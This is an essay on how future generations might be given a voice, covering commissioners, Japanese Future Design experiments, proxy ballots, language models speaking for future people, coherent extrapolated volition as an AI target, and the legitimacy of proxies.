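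The European Union (EU) has moved faster. Glenn Micallef has been its Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport since 2024, and the European Commission adopted a strategy on intergenerational fairness in March 2026. Tilbury, Gibraltar's former commissioner for future generations, contrasts this favourably with the UN. But Micallef belongs to the EU's executive, so he is not a guardian, and much of the strategy is about people already alive. It covers jobs, housing and healthcare, and gives a "Youth Check", which examines how major proposals would affect young people, a firmer place in EU law-making. The planned index of intergenerational fairness could be more useful to future people, depending on what it includes.

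In Spain's Balearic Islands, a citizens' petition led to a law requiring a commission for future generations. Averchenkova and colleagues give a date for the commission, but it did not exist when they wrote three years after that date. Amsterdam University Medical Center has a commissioner who works largely unpaid and focuses on health. In 2026 the commissioner gave the Dutch parliament's health committee a miniature chair as a symbolic seat for future generations.

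The most unusual new bodies are in Cameroon, where five traditional kingdoms with a combined population of 60,000 to 80,000 have set up Indigenous commissions for future generations. In Mbessa, the chair selects about twelve members for their skills, their standing and a balance of age and sex. The commission works on seed protection, local medicine and the damage done by coffee and eucalyptus growing, and challenges traditional practices it considers unsustainable, such as hunting royal animals. It has no budget of its own, and armed conflict in the region has limited its work. Rose's survey could not have included it, because he looked only at democracies, and only at bodies with access to a parliament or government. The commission gets its authority from a king, so its survival depends on his continued support rather than on elections.

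## Asking people, or language models, to speak as future generations

Since the early 2010s, researchers in Japan have asked ordinary people to spend a meeting speaking as members of a later generation, a method they call Future Design. It costs far less than a commissioner and creates no permanent office that ministers might resent. More recently, other researchers have suggested giving the role to a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots.

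Economists usually take people's preferences as given and look for rules that produce good results anyway. Tatsuyoshi Saijo, the economist who founded Future Design, wants to change those preferences. He aims to awaken "futurability", the ability to take pleasure in the happiness of future generations even when it means giving something up oneself (Saijo 2025, *Future design*). In the formula for a present-indexed target, this means raising c̄, the average concern that living people have for those who come later.

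### A game with later players

Saijo, Yoshio Kamijo and two colleagues first tested the idea in 2014 on students at Kochi University of Technology. Three students made up a "generation" and had ten minutes to agree on option A or B and on how to share the money. The first generation would get 3,600 yen for A or 2,700 yen for B. If it chose A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next generation, but if it chose B, they stayed the same.

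If five groups in a row choose A, they receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, for a total of 9,000 yen. If all five choose B, each receives 2,700 yen, for a total of 13,500 yen. But each group always gets 900 yen more by choosing A, and later groups cannot reward or punish an earlier one.

In some of these chains, the experimenters told one student in each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow. They paid all three students in the same way, so each had the same financial reason to prefer A. Groups with such a member chose B in 21 of 35 cases (60 percent), compared with 7 of 25 (28 percent) for groups without one.

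The role also affected the students who did not have it. In groups with a speaker for later players, 54 percent of the other members ended up favouring B, compared with 28 percent of students in ordinary groups. About three in ten of the speakers still ended up favouring A.

The 60 groups provide weaker evidence than 60 independent groups would, because they belonged to only twelve chains and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Japanese students may also have wanted to do what their professors seemed to expect. And the later players sat in a waiting room where the others could see them, whereas people making decisions today cannot see those who will be born in 2100.

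The speakers also knew exactly what later players wanted, which was more money. The game can therefore test whether a proxy reduces what Setälä calls negligence, but not whether a proxy misrepresents what future people want.

When researchers repeated the experiment in Dhaka, Bangladesh, the speaker made no difference, and about 30 percent of groups chose B either way. The researchers then had all the participants first take the role of the next generation and say what they would want the current one to choose, then return to the present and choose again. A majority vote settled any disagreement. Saijo reports that more than 80 percent of groups then chose B. This makes sense, because people who have just asked for B on behalf of the next generation have to contradict themselves to take A.

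### Yahaba in 2060

In 2015, Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, became the first municipality to use the method on a large scale. The national government had asked local authorities for a vision of 2060. Over six months, some residents discussed the future as themselves, while others imagined that they had travelled to 2060 without ageing. The second group wore *happi*, short festival coats, to help them get into the role.

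The residents who spoke as themselves mostly projected current worries into the future, such as a shortage of nursing homes. Those who spoke as residents of 2060 were more inventive, and proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park dedicated to Kenji Miyazawa, a famous author who had climbed it and used it as inspiration for a novel. The park is an attractive idea but poor evidence of what residents will want in 2060, because Miyazawa matters to people in Yahaba now and nobody knows whether their grandchildren will read him.

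A later session on the water supply is more impressive. The same citizens proposed raising water rates, and the town later did so. People seldom volunteer to pay more for water, and any future resident will need it. But we cannot tell from one town whether the council would have raised the rates anyway, and this account comes from the method's founder.

Yahaba declared itself a "Future Design Town" in 2018, and other cities and Japan's finance ministry have since taken up Future Design. In *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, Hara, Ikenaga and Arai (2025) tried the method with municipal policymakers on water, a usual concern of ordinary residents.

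According to Saijo, splitting participants into present and future groups often ends in deadlock, because each group defends its own side. Many sessions now instead ask everyone to discuss a problem as themselves, then judge decisions that earlier generations made, and finally speak as future people. Each participant has to reconcile the different views, which seems to produce more workable proposals.

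Saijo's impression from many sessions is that older people cling to the status quo when they speak as themselves, but become more creative than younger people when they speak as future generations. He admits that nobody has tested this systematically. If it is true, it would weaken the case for governments treating the young as the natural representatives of future generations.

### An extra ballot

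A simpler idea is to give some voters a second ballot to cast for people who cannot vote. It grew out of a proposal by the demographer Paul Demeny to let parents vote on behalf of their children. A voter casting a ballot for future people has to guess what they want, whereas parents can at least ask a teenager.

Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues (2019), in *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation*, put students into groups of three. Two played the present generation and voted, while the third played the future generation and had no vote. The voters could give everyone 500 yen, or take 600 each and leave 300 for the third player. In one version, one of the voters also had a second ballot, which the instructions described as a vote on behalf of the future generation. About 70 percent of these voters chose the equal split on the second ballot, compared with 31 percent on their own ballot, but about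 three in ten used the second ballot for the option that paid them more.

Even an honest second ballot has a limited effect. When a voter casts one ballot for themselves and one for the future, the two cancel out and the other voter decides. Based on the experiment's figures, the equal split would win at most about 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent under ordinary voting.

Voters with one ballot may also resent the arrangement. When the experimenters did not explain why someone else had two, the share of one-ballot voters who supported the equal split fell from 35 to 30 percent. The drop is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it did not appear when the instructions gave the reason.

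In *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, Katsuki and Hizen (2020) replaced the discussion in the game with options A and B by a secret ballot. They collected votes from 144 students and used a computer to combine them into millions of possible groups. Only about half of the ballots students cast on behalf of later groups went to B, so these extra ballots slightly raised the share of groups choosing B.

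Because students might be unusually selfish or unusually eager to please, Miyake, Hizen and Saijo (2023) recruited 54 members of the public at a university festival for *Proxy Voting for Future Generations*. Voters cast 18 ballots on the future player's behalf. Five went to the option that was best for the voter and worst for the future player, and all five came from people who had also chosen that option on their own ballot. The share of votes for the two options that treated the future player better rose from 47 to 52 percent, which is well within chance. With only 36 voters, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

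Older voters were more generous to the future player. After the researchers controlled for age, parents were less generous than people without children. The sample was small, so this is only a hint, but Miyake and colleagues also describe an online experiment with 2,000 parents that had a similar result. The parents proposed donations to charities working for a better future, and everyone gave the median amount. When parents of young children could enter a second amount on their children's behalf, the donation went down.

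### Why talking did better than voting

| Change to the game | Where | Sustainable choices without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member speaks for later groups | Kochi | 28% | 60% |
| One member speaks for later groups | Dhaka | About 30% | About 30% |
| Everyone plays the next generation first | Dhaka | About 30% | Over 80% |
| Groups' reasons are public and kept for later groups | Nepal | 64% | 85% |
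| One member has an extra ballot | Kochi | 9% | 15% |
| Every member has an extra ballot | Kochi | 9% | 17% |

These experiments used different people in different years, so the table can't prove that one design is better than another. But the pattern is fairly clear. The changes that worked made people say something to one another or explain themselves, while the extra ballots let them decide in private.

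An extra ballot changes how the organisers count votes but doesn't change c̄, because nobody hears an argument that could change their mind. In the Kochi discussions, by contrast, the speaker won over others in the group. The failure in Dhaka shows that one speaker is not always enough, and that it may help if everyone takes the role.

Katsuki and Hizen compare their result with an earlier experiment by other researchers in which voting worked very well. In that game, five players took units from a shared pool, and if they took too many in total, the next generation got nothing. Most players took a modest amount, but a greedy few usually depleted the pool. When everyone instead had to take the median of the amounts the players voted for, the pool nearly always survived. Voting helped because most players already wanted to save the pool and only needed to restrain the others. In the Kochi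 game, most players wanted A, so the vote resulted in A.

The result from Nepal suggests that having to explain a decision can change it, which is encouraging for the Welsh and Belgian duties to give reasons. However, the stakes in all these games were tiny. Choosing B in the Kochi game cost each student about 300 yen, roughly the price of a coffee. A government that freezes arsenic for a century or closes its coal mines asks people to give up much more, and those willing to give up 300 yen may not be willing to give up their jobs.

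### Language models in the empty chair

A language model could speak as future generations in every committee meeting without anyone having to recruit participants. Stanford PACS's *PACS news / February 13, 2024* (2024) describes a proposal by the researchers Scheuermann and Aristidou for an "AI Voice" that would speak for silent stakeholders, including animals, nature and future generations.

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried something similar for living people who were missing from a meeting. Their software followed the discussion at an assembly of 19 students on how to make a campus greener, identified three kinds of people the decisions might affect, and wrote a short biography and a list of objections for each. One frequent character was the owner of a small local business. Students said the tool raised points they had overlooked, and two groups later proposed questions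 about small businesses for an expert panel. Others found some of the output too general, and one student warned that it could become a "poor substitute" for inviting the people themselves.

Much like the time travellers in Yahaba, the tool brought up drawbacks that the people in the room had not considered. It need not be very accurate for this purpose, because the students can check the imaginary shop owner's concerns with a real shop owner nearby.

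Accuracy matters much more if the model's answers are meant to count as somebody's views. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) cites studies in which models predicted survey answers and even votes on policies "with high fidelity". Fulay and Roy are more cautious, citing evidence that models do worse on the views of minorities and often caricature them, although giving a model much more information about a person helps.

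Researchers have suggested several ways to check such a stand-in. *Justice After Identity* (2026) recommends giving the same moral dilemmas to real people and to models with matching identities. A model that answers for a retired farmer with a disabled son should not answer as if farming were all that mattered to him. *Habermolt* (2026) adopts Jarrett and colleagues' definition, under which an AI agent represents a person faithfully if the group reaches the outcome the person would have reached. It also says the person should be able to inspect what the agent said and correct it.

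These checks all require a real person, so none would work for future people. Scheuermann and Aristidou suggest reducing a model's biases through expert involvement, openness and better public understanding of AI. Those are sensible precautions, but the experts can't consult future people either.

The closest attempt to simulate future people seems to be an experiment on climate messages. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) had American parents read either a plain report on life in 2050, an AI-written letter from a stranger in that year, or an AI-written letter that claimed to come from their own child. Each text described one future with little climate action and another with a lot. The final sample contained 1,654 parents.

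Both kinds of letter increased parents' empathy for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on whether parents donated a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letters also made the better future seem less likely. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers counted only parents who had opened both scenarios. They planned equal groups but ended up with 659 readers of the report and 480 of the letter from a child, and parents who finished a letter may have differed from those who gave up.

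In this experiment, the researchers took the two futures from a present-day climate simulator and the model turned them into letters, so the letters are not evidence of what people in 2050 will value. The "future child" was a living child imagined as older, not someone yet to be born. The moving letter had less effect than a fellow student who argued back did in the Kochi experiment, although parents deciding about climate policy faced a very different choice from students sharing a few thousand yen.

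### Why nobody can check a model of future people

A researcher can test how well a model represents the views of Welsh farmers by comparing its answers with the farmers' own. Researchers can't do this for people who will be born in 2120, so the model's answers could be fluent, consistent and completely wrong without anyone alive today finding out.

A language model speaking as future generations is likely to be wrong about anything that changes. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) points out that language models encode the norms of the period their training text comes from, and cites evidence that they perform worse on periods missing from that text. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) also questions whether models trained on today's cultures can represent a change in values. Everything written about 2150 is by people who have not seen it, so a model speaking as someone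 from that year will presumably mix current forecasts, current campaigns and science fiction. The residents of Yahaba were also guessing about the future, but their festival coats made that obvious.

Developers might be able to partly test how well a model predicts future values by training it only on text from before 1950 and asking it what people in 2020 would value. If it predicted the change in attitudes to homosexuality, for example, its guesses about 2100 would deserve more attention. But only a few such tests are possible, and a model that predicted one change could still miss a later one.

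A prediction could also cause the outcome it forecasts. If ministers stopped supporting the Welsh language because a model had forecast its decline, the language might well die out, but that would not show they had been right to stop.

*From Delegates to Trustees* suggests that a model could act as a trustee, which serves people's best interests even when they would have voted differently. Most researchers instead judge a model as a delegate, by how closely it matches what people say they want. A model that speaks for future people would have to be a trustee, since there are no stated wishes for it to match. But its designers must first decide what is good for future people, so the model's answers would partly reflect the designers' views.

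The role can still be useful. In 1951, someone at the Giant Mine with the job of speaking for Yellowknife in 2020 could have asked what would happen to the arsenic if the permafrost melted. The speaker would have needed to know only that the town's future residents would not want to be poisoned, and engineers could have looked into the answer. A language model can ask that kind of question too. But if the speaker had said that people in 2020 would prefer mining jobs to a clean lake, the managers could not have checked, and the role would have given a guess more authority than it deserved.

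## AI targets built from people alive now

Using a language model to represent people in 2120 requires guessing what they will value. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligence, avoids this by starting only from people who already exist.

### How CEV works

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

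Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed target for a superintelligent AI. The AI would model each living person's mind and work out what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had grown up further in the company of everyone else. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes strongly agreed. For example, it would stop another AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would object, but it would not intervene on pizza toppings, because people would probably still disagree about them. Both examples come from Arbital's online reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligence.

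Agreement does not mean a majority vote. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear wish of 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 percent. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially when it extrapolates people a long way. Suppose our distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. (Yudkowsky soon came to doubt that programmers should fix such rules in advance.)

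Those distant selves are the AI's projections of how living people would develop, so they include nobody born after the process starts.

The programmers therefore decide whose minds the AI will model before it extrapolates anything. Yudkowsky would begin with humanity's billions "as they exist today". He calls the first version of CEV an initial dynamic, meaning a starting procedure that can rewrite itself, so those billions could decide in a later round to admit others, such as chimpanzees. In the formula for a present-indexed target, the programmers choose L, the set of people who count, and the people in L may then change L.

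Yudkowsky acknowledges that this leaves out "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" to come, which might seem to matter far more than the six billion people alive in 2004. But he says that the six billion "carry the seed complexity", because later minds will grow out of theirs, and that some of the key decisions rightly belong to those six billion. This explains why the future depends on people alive now, but not why only they should have a say. That dependence is also the reason to worry about the people who come later.

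### Why start with existing humans?

Arbital defends the choice by comparing existing humans with animals, with all intelligent beings anywhere, and with the dead.

If programmers gave mammals a say and this turned out to be wrong, the error could be permanent, since the mammals would have a say in whether to correct it. If it is right to include them, existing humans should realise this on reflection and can include them later. Extrapolated animals might also want terrible things, such as ruling as gods over suffering animals. People who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them.

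Arbital admits that some of these arguments would also let the programmers extrapolate only themselves, on the grounds that including everyone else might be a mistake and could always be done later. So the defence relies heavily on politics. A stranger on another continent might support the project, tolerate it or get angry about it, whereas a cow will do none of these. "Everyone alive" is therefore a Schelling point for rival groups, an option that people converge on because it stands out.

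The same reasoning excludes the dead, although their values are not especially strange and some of them helped found the field. The physicist Leo Szilard, in Arbital's words, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us", and the living can still decide to include him.

### The same arguments applied to future people

Arbital does not consider future people as a separate group, and its arguments fit them less well than they fit cows.

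The worry about a permanent error is weaker for future people than for animals, because people reasonably disagree about whether a mouse's wishes should count, but few would deny that people born in 2100 will matter. The greater danger is in measurement, since programmers would have to write in somebody's account of what future people want, and that account might be hard to remove. This is a good reason to be careful about how future people get a say. But leaving them out could also be an error, so giving them no weight isn't obviously the cautious starting point.

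The living could include future people later, but they would be correcting an error that benefits themselves. Yudkowsky accepts that a selfish majority might instead rewrite the procedure to include only themselves. He imagines a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them. The rule might pass because it would not hurt any of the six billion voters, apart from upsetting those who care about fairness. The victims would be future people, because they do not exist at the time of the vote. Yudkowsky also guesses that the living might impose a bill of rights on their descendants forever, even if the descendants changed their minds.

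Arbital suggests a safeguard against a selfish majority. The AI would also extrapolate the people who contributed to the project, and they could accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would start again without the parts of people's minds that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. The living have nearly unchecked power over future people, so this could help a great deal, but only if "everyone else" includes people who do not exist yet. Arbital leaves that open.

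Future people's strange values are not a good reason to exclude them either. Yudkowsky is sure that something about the far future would horrify us, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He raises this as a reason to hesitate before giving people in the past a veto over the future.

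A more serious difficulty is that the AI would help to determine what future people want. Arbital says designers ought to take account of what our descendants would predictably want in a million years. But it rejects asking an AI to forecast the views of a later civilisation, partly because the AI's actions would change the answer. A system that had to satisfy future people could do so by bringing about people who are easy to satisfy. Baum describes a related case. Humanity might prefer not to become technologically enhanced "posthumans", so whether posthumans ever exist could depend on whether the AI counts their wish to exist.

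This circularity is probably the best argument for keeping future people's wishes out of CEV. It is a much weaker argument against protecting a minimum, such as drinkable water, for whoever turns out to be alive.

The political argument does apply to future people, who can't fund a project, block it or protest against it. But it rests on who can cause trouble, which is a poor guide to who deserves a say. It may not even support a target built from everyone alive. A commenter on Arbital's page points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to cause trouble. The commenter also doubts that "everyone alive" stands out so clearly as the group to choose, since a rich person could demand weight in proportion to influence, and a parent of many children could demand weight for future generations.

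### Infants and the unborn

Arbital departs from the political argument by including very young children, uncontacted tribes and any frozen patients whom doctors might one day revive. None of them can help or hinder the project, but Arbital gives four reasons for including them.

| Arbital's reason for including powerless living people | Does it apply to future people? |
|---|---|
| Ignoring them seems worse than ignoring the powerless dead | Partly: they are not alive, but unlike the dead they will live with the result |
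| They will be present in the future | Yes |
| Their relatives might take offence | Partly: many people hope to have grandchildren |
| It keeps the boundary simple | No: nobody can list them in advance |

The strongest reason for including infants, that they will be present in the future, applies at least as well to people born later. A baby born a minute before the programmers fix the list would have the same say as any adult, while one born a minute after would have none. Any cutoff treats some nearly identical people differently, including the voting age, but a teenager who just misses an election can vote in the next one, whereas the second baby might never get a say.

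The claim that designers can measure an infant's values but not those of someone unborn is also less certain than it seems. Yudkowsky doubts that a six-month-old's mind contains any wish to become an adult human. To extrapolate the infant's values, the AI would have to imagine an upbringing and include the values of the resulting adult. The AI could start from an existing brain and family, but much of the answer would still come from assumptions about the upbringing, as it would for a child born next year.

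The main remaining advantage of drawing the line at birth is simplicity, which matters if the aim is to stop people from fighting over who is on the list.

### Fixing the list at a date

In online discussions of CEV, some people worry that a list of everyone alive would give groups a reason to change who is alive. They could extend the lives of people who share their values or, at worst, kill people who don't. One suggestion is to count everyone alive at a particular moment. This would also let the calculation finish, since births and deaths would otherwise keep changing the list. But anyone born after that moment would be excluded unless the people on the list chose to include them.

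Others think it shouldn't matter morally whether somebody has just died or is about to be born, and they fear a tyranny of the present. Under one proposal, the AI would first extrapolate the wishes of people alive now, but use them only to decide what counts as a human being. It would then extrapolate the wishes of everyone who fits that description, including future people and perhaps people who might have existed but never will.

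Critics reply that if the living would choose this rule on reflection, ordinary CEV would produce it anyway, and if they wouldn't, they are probably too selfish for the rest of the process to go well. Critics also argue that a faction that disliked the rule would have a reason to seize control before it took effect, and that if the description covers every possible human, the people who actually live could be a tiny minority. The last objection seems the strongest, because a rule meant to keep the present generation from dominating later ones would then give most of the influence to people who never exist.

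Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose a list that changes over time. They picture the will of humanity as a large table with a row for every human alive at time t. Each column holds a statement about the future, such as a wish about global temperature. The entry wᵢⱼ records how well statement j fits the will of person i. If mⱼₖ is how well statement j fits a possible future k, then

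fit of future k with person i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ mⱼₖ

An AI target built from the preferences of people alive now can reflect concern for future people, as when a parent wants their future children never to starve. It includes future people's own preferences only once they are born.

This is fairer than a fixed date, because someone born in 2060 would start to count in 2060, much as new voters do in a democracy. But it can't protect them from anything irreversible that happens earlier. A person born in Yellowknife in 1990 would have started to count decades after the Giant Mine's managers began to pump arsenic underground.

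Konya and colleagues also show that designers could directly measure only a small share of even living people's judgments. If every human contributed one statement and spent a year judging others' statements at ten seconds each, they would fill in only 0.04 percent of a table of every person's judgment of every statement. An AI would have to infer nearly all of the table, though living people could at least correct some of its mistakes.

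### Is the concern of the living enough?

Many defenders of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) think it already covers future people, because the living people whose wishes it extrapolates care about them. Extrapolation might strengthen that concern, since some people neglect the people of 2150 only because they have never thought about them. According to Arbital, a small group strongly opposed to cruelty could protect animals, because most people would gain little from cruelty in a world with a superintelligence. A committed minority might protect future people in the same way whenever doing so requires very little sacrifice from the living.

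However, the minority would have to use some of its own influence for this. Arbital's view is that people who want to protect animals should use some of their influence to do so, and that this is fair to people who don't care about animals. The same arrangement seems less fair for future people, because anyone who ignored them could use all their influence for their own interests, while those who spoke up for them would have less left for themselves.

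Designers can't safely solve this by giving committed minorities as much power as possible. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepts a warning from Thomas Cederborg about a form of bargaining in which a random person becomes dictator if the talks fail. If 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the other 99 percent might give up the entire future to avoid the risk.

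In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), DeepMind researcher Gabriel agrees that an AI could serve future people because living people care about them, but he expects this concern to weaken for more distant generations. He would rather protect future people on the grounds that they have value in their own right.

This weakening can change what the system chooses. Suppose the living give the next generation's interests a weight of one half, and the weight halves with each generation after that, so generation k has a weight of (1/2)ᵏ. In the earlier toxic dust example, burial is worth 1 to each living person and does 30 units of harm to future people. If all the harm falls on the fourth generation, it counts as 30/16, or about 1.9, and the system chooses the safer method. If it falls on the fifth, it counts as 30/32, or about 0.9, and the system buries the dust. For the tenth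 generation, the harm would have to exceed 1,024 to prevent the burial.

The halving is an invented figure, and real concern may fade more slowly. But if concern keeps shrinking towards zero, then however large a harm is, people alive now won't protect people far enough in the future from it.

Baum is more pessimistic than Gabriel. He thinks leaving children out of an AI target might not matter much, because the target would include their parents, who invest heavily in them. Distant generations have nobody so attached to them. Since studies typically find that people value the future less than the present, Baum concludes that future generations will probably get little consideration unless designers give them standing from the start.

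The problem can arise without a superintelligence. Baum imagines a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to travel. One study found that a car's energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on its programming. The passengers gain from a faster journey, while other people, including some not yet born, suffer much of the harm from the pollution.

Extrapolation may not fix this. Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, notes that a person can be rational and fully informed and still want to harm others. Baum cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that having children is wrong because creating people can harm them but cannot benefit them. If extrapolation led most people to Benatar's view, an AI could satisfy their concern for future people by preventing anyone from being born. Baum claims only that nobody knows how often long reflection makes a person's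 values worse, not that this outcome is likely.

The two sides mostly disagree about what people would want after a process that nobody can run. Future people would badly need standing unless informed people would care as much about the fifth generation as about the first, in which case it would add little. This uncertainty favours giving future people some standing, provided that it doesn't simply hand power to whoever speaks for them.

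### Who shapes the models in use

No company builds its models with CEV. Developers usually rely on written principles and on judgments about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such techniques typically combine the preferences of many individuals and overlook how much their values conflict. The people comparing answers are all alive now, and they have little reason to think about future generations when choosing between two recipes or two pieces of code.

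Models now do part of this work. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic replaced a simpler list of principles for its Claude models with a new "constitution" in January 2026. Claude uses the document to write training examples and to rank possible responses, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic also sought comments from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier versions of Claude.

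OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company based one earlier revision partly on outside feedback, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

Both companies therefore listen to outsiders, but they write the documents themselves. The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's text does not settle who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. By contrast, Hungary's parliament needed a two-thirds majority to rewrite the constitution that protects its deputy ombudsman.

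Public consultation could bring in many more people. Konya and colleagues describe how Taiwan used an online discussion tool to shape its rules on ride-sharing, and how United Nations peacemakers used another in Libya. They wrote in 2023 that using such tools for AI was promising but very new. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, proposing that everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate the norms for its particular role. Either approach would probably be fairer to the living than a document written by one company, but future people can't take part in either.

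A company could add a sentence about future generations to its specification, and this might improve a model's advice on nuclear waste. But the sentence would not give future people standing, because the company could delete it and would decide what it meant whenever future people's interests conflicted with a customer's. Hungary's constitution also mentions future generations, but the ombudsman still lost the power to sue polluters. By Rose's definition, such a sentence would not even create a proxy, because nobody would have accepted the job of speaking for future people.

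## How a proxy's own agenda gets in, and proposed safeguards

If a company appointed a proxy for future people when it set an AI's target, the proxy would have opinions of their own. Those opinions can become an agenda even if the proxy is honest. Someone who sincerely believes that people in 2150 will share the proxy's tastes can do as much damage in the role as someone who lies, and is harder to detect.

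### Four ways in

The simplest way to influence a proxy is to choose who does the job. When Hungary's parliament limited the job to environmental lawyers, it largely decided which of future people's interests the proxy would represent. Independence from voters doesn't solve this. As González-Ricoy points out, it removes a pressure to be short-sighted but gives officials no reason to look further ahead. Expertise doesn't solve it either, since central bankers and judges seem about as partisan as ordinary citizens.

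An agenda can also enter through the interests that a proxy attributes to future people, as when the Welsh commissioner called for a Real Living Wage. Setälä adds that future people's interests will conflict. For example, people in 2060 might want to drain an aquifer that people in 2160 would want preserved. A proxy who speaks for "future generations" as a single group has to take a side in such conflicts, perhaps without noticing.

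A proxy can slant its work without saying anything false, through its choice of which decisions to contest. Israel's commissioner independently decided which bills concerned future generations, according to *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations* (Rose, 2016). Suppose a commissioner has time to oppose 50 of 1,000 bills. If all 50 are road schemes, and none is a pension increase that later taxpayers must fund, the work as a whole would favour one side of politics even if each opinion were sound.

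Finally, a proxy can trade its influence for something else. A commissioner who can delay a bill might let it through in return for a bigger budget or a clause on an unrelated subject. Israel's commissioner, Shoham, settled changes privately before writing an opinion, which saved time but made it hard for outsiders to see what each side had given up. Nothing suggests that he abused the arrangement. Officials can also divert funds, and González-Ricoy notes that this is easier under cover of a long-term project than a short-term one, because nobody expects a return for decades.

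### Can anyone represent future people?

Some critics doubt that any living person can represent future people, however good the safeguards. Different authors supply different parts of the case, which goes roughly like this:

1. Future people have no interests yet, and today's laws do not bind them, so they have no claim to a say in those laws.
2. Even if they had a claim, nobody could speak for people who cannot authorise or correct their representative.
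3. A proxy is therefore a living person with more power than other living people.
4. Citizens and politicians can consider the future without giving anyone extra power.

Könczöl (2013), in *Future Generations and Deliberative Democracy*, argues that people who do not exist cannot hold actual rights or interests now. He would rely instead on living people's concern for them, so their protection would depend on c̄, the average concern of the living. Defenders reply that an action today can harm an interest that arises later. A bomb hidden in a school with a hundred-year timer would kill children who had an interest in staying alive, although none of them existed when the timer started. Beyleveld and colleagues (2015), in *Why and how should we represent future generations in policymaking?*, use the philosopher Alan Gewirth's moral theory to argue that future people have human rights that policymakers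 can represent.

Rose sets out a narrower argument by the political theorist Ludvig Beckman. Beckman thinks people are entitled to a say in the laws that apply to them. Future people can repeal any law they dislike, so in his view a law applies to them only if they affirm it. Rose replies that generations overlap. A person born the day after parliament passes a law has to obey it long before people born after the law can outvote those born before it. If everyone voted from 18 and died at 80, and all age groups were the same size, the younger group would need 49 years to become a majority of voters. Rose also points out that political decisions have physical effects as well as legal ones. Repealing a law from 1951 would not remove the arsenic in Yellowknife.

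Rose's replies are convincing, but they show only that future people deserve consideration. They leave open who may speak for them.

The critics' hardest objection to answer is that future people have not authorised anyone to represent them, and defenders mostly look for a substitute for that authorisation. Byskov and Hyams, in *Who should represent future generations in climate planning*, propose a test of "hypothetical acceptance", which a candidate presumably passes if future people would accept them as their representative. That would rule out the owner of a leaking mine. In less obvious cases, though, a living person has to guess what future people would accept, which brings back the original problem.

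Rose argues that the living can't avoid shaping later lives, and that even a promise to leave future people free would impose a value on them. He therefore recommends "reflective paternalism", in which the living admit that they are deciding for others and try to do it carefully. This is honest, but it more or less means accepting that a proxy is not a representative in the usual democratic sense.

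Jensen (2015), in *Future generations in democracy*, says that supporters of representing future generations overlook how it harms democracy: it breaks political equality, undermines autonomy and may distort deliberation. Jensen prefers impartial deliberation that gives enough consideration to everyone affected. The Welsh duty on public bodies comes close to this, but some of those bodies have barely considered the duty. People can easily neglect a duty they share with everyone else. Still, Jensen's alternative has the advantage of giving nobody extra power to misuse.

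Defenders also object to the comparison. González-Ricoy argues that existing institutions need justifying as much as new ones do, since leaving future people out is also a choice, and it benefits the people who make it. John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* goes further. It argues that the present generation already has immense power over later ones, so a system that gives some living people extra influence on behalf of future people may be more legitimate than one that treats the living equally and ignores everyone else. This argument fails if proxies use that influence for their own agenda, because the living then lose some of their equality and future people gain nothing.

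The more power a proxy has, the harder it is to defend. González-Ricoy associates Beckman and Fredrick Uggla with the view that purely advisory bodies largely escape questions of legitimacy because they cannot coerce anyone. He finds this too lenient, since an adviser can still misuse public funds, but he agrees that bodies with coercive power must meet a higher standard. A proxy who can demand a written answer is therefore fairly easy to defend, but one whose answers go straight into an AI target is much harder to defend, since no parliament may be able to overrule them.

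### A separate electorate

In 1996 the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed reserving seats in parliament for deputies who would represent future people. A special electorate would choose them. González-Ricoy describes this electorate as environmental activists voting for fellow activists, and Rose as sustainability experts. In either version, deputies seeking re-election would have to please voters who care about the distant future.

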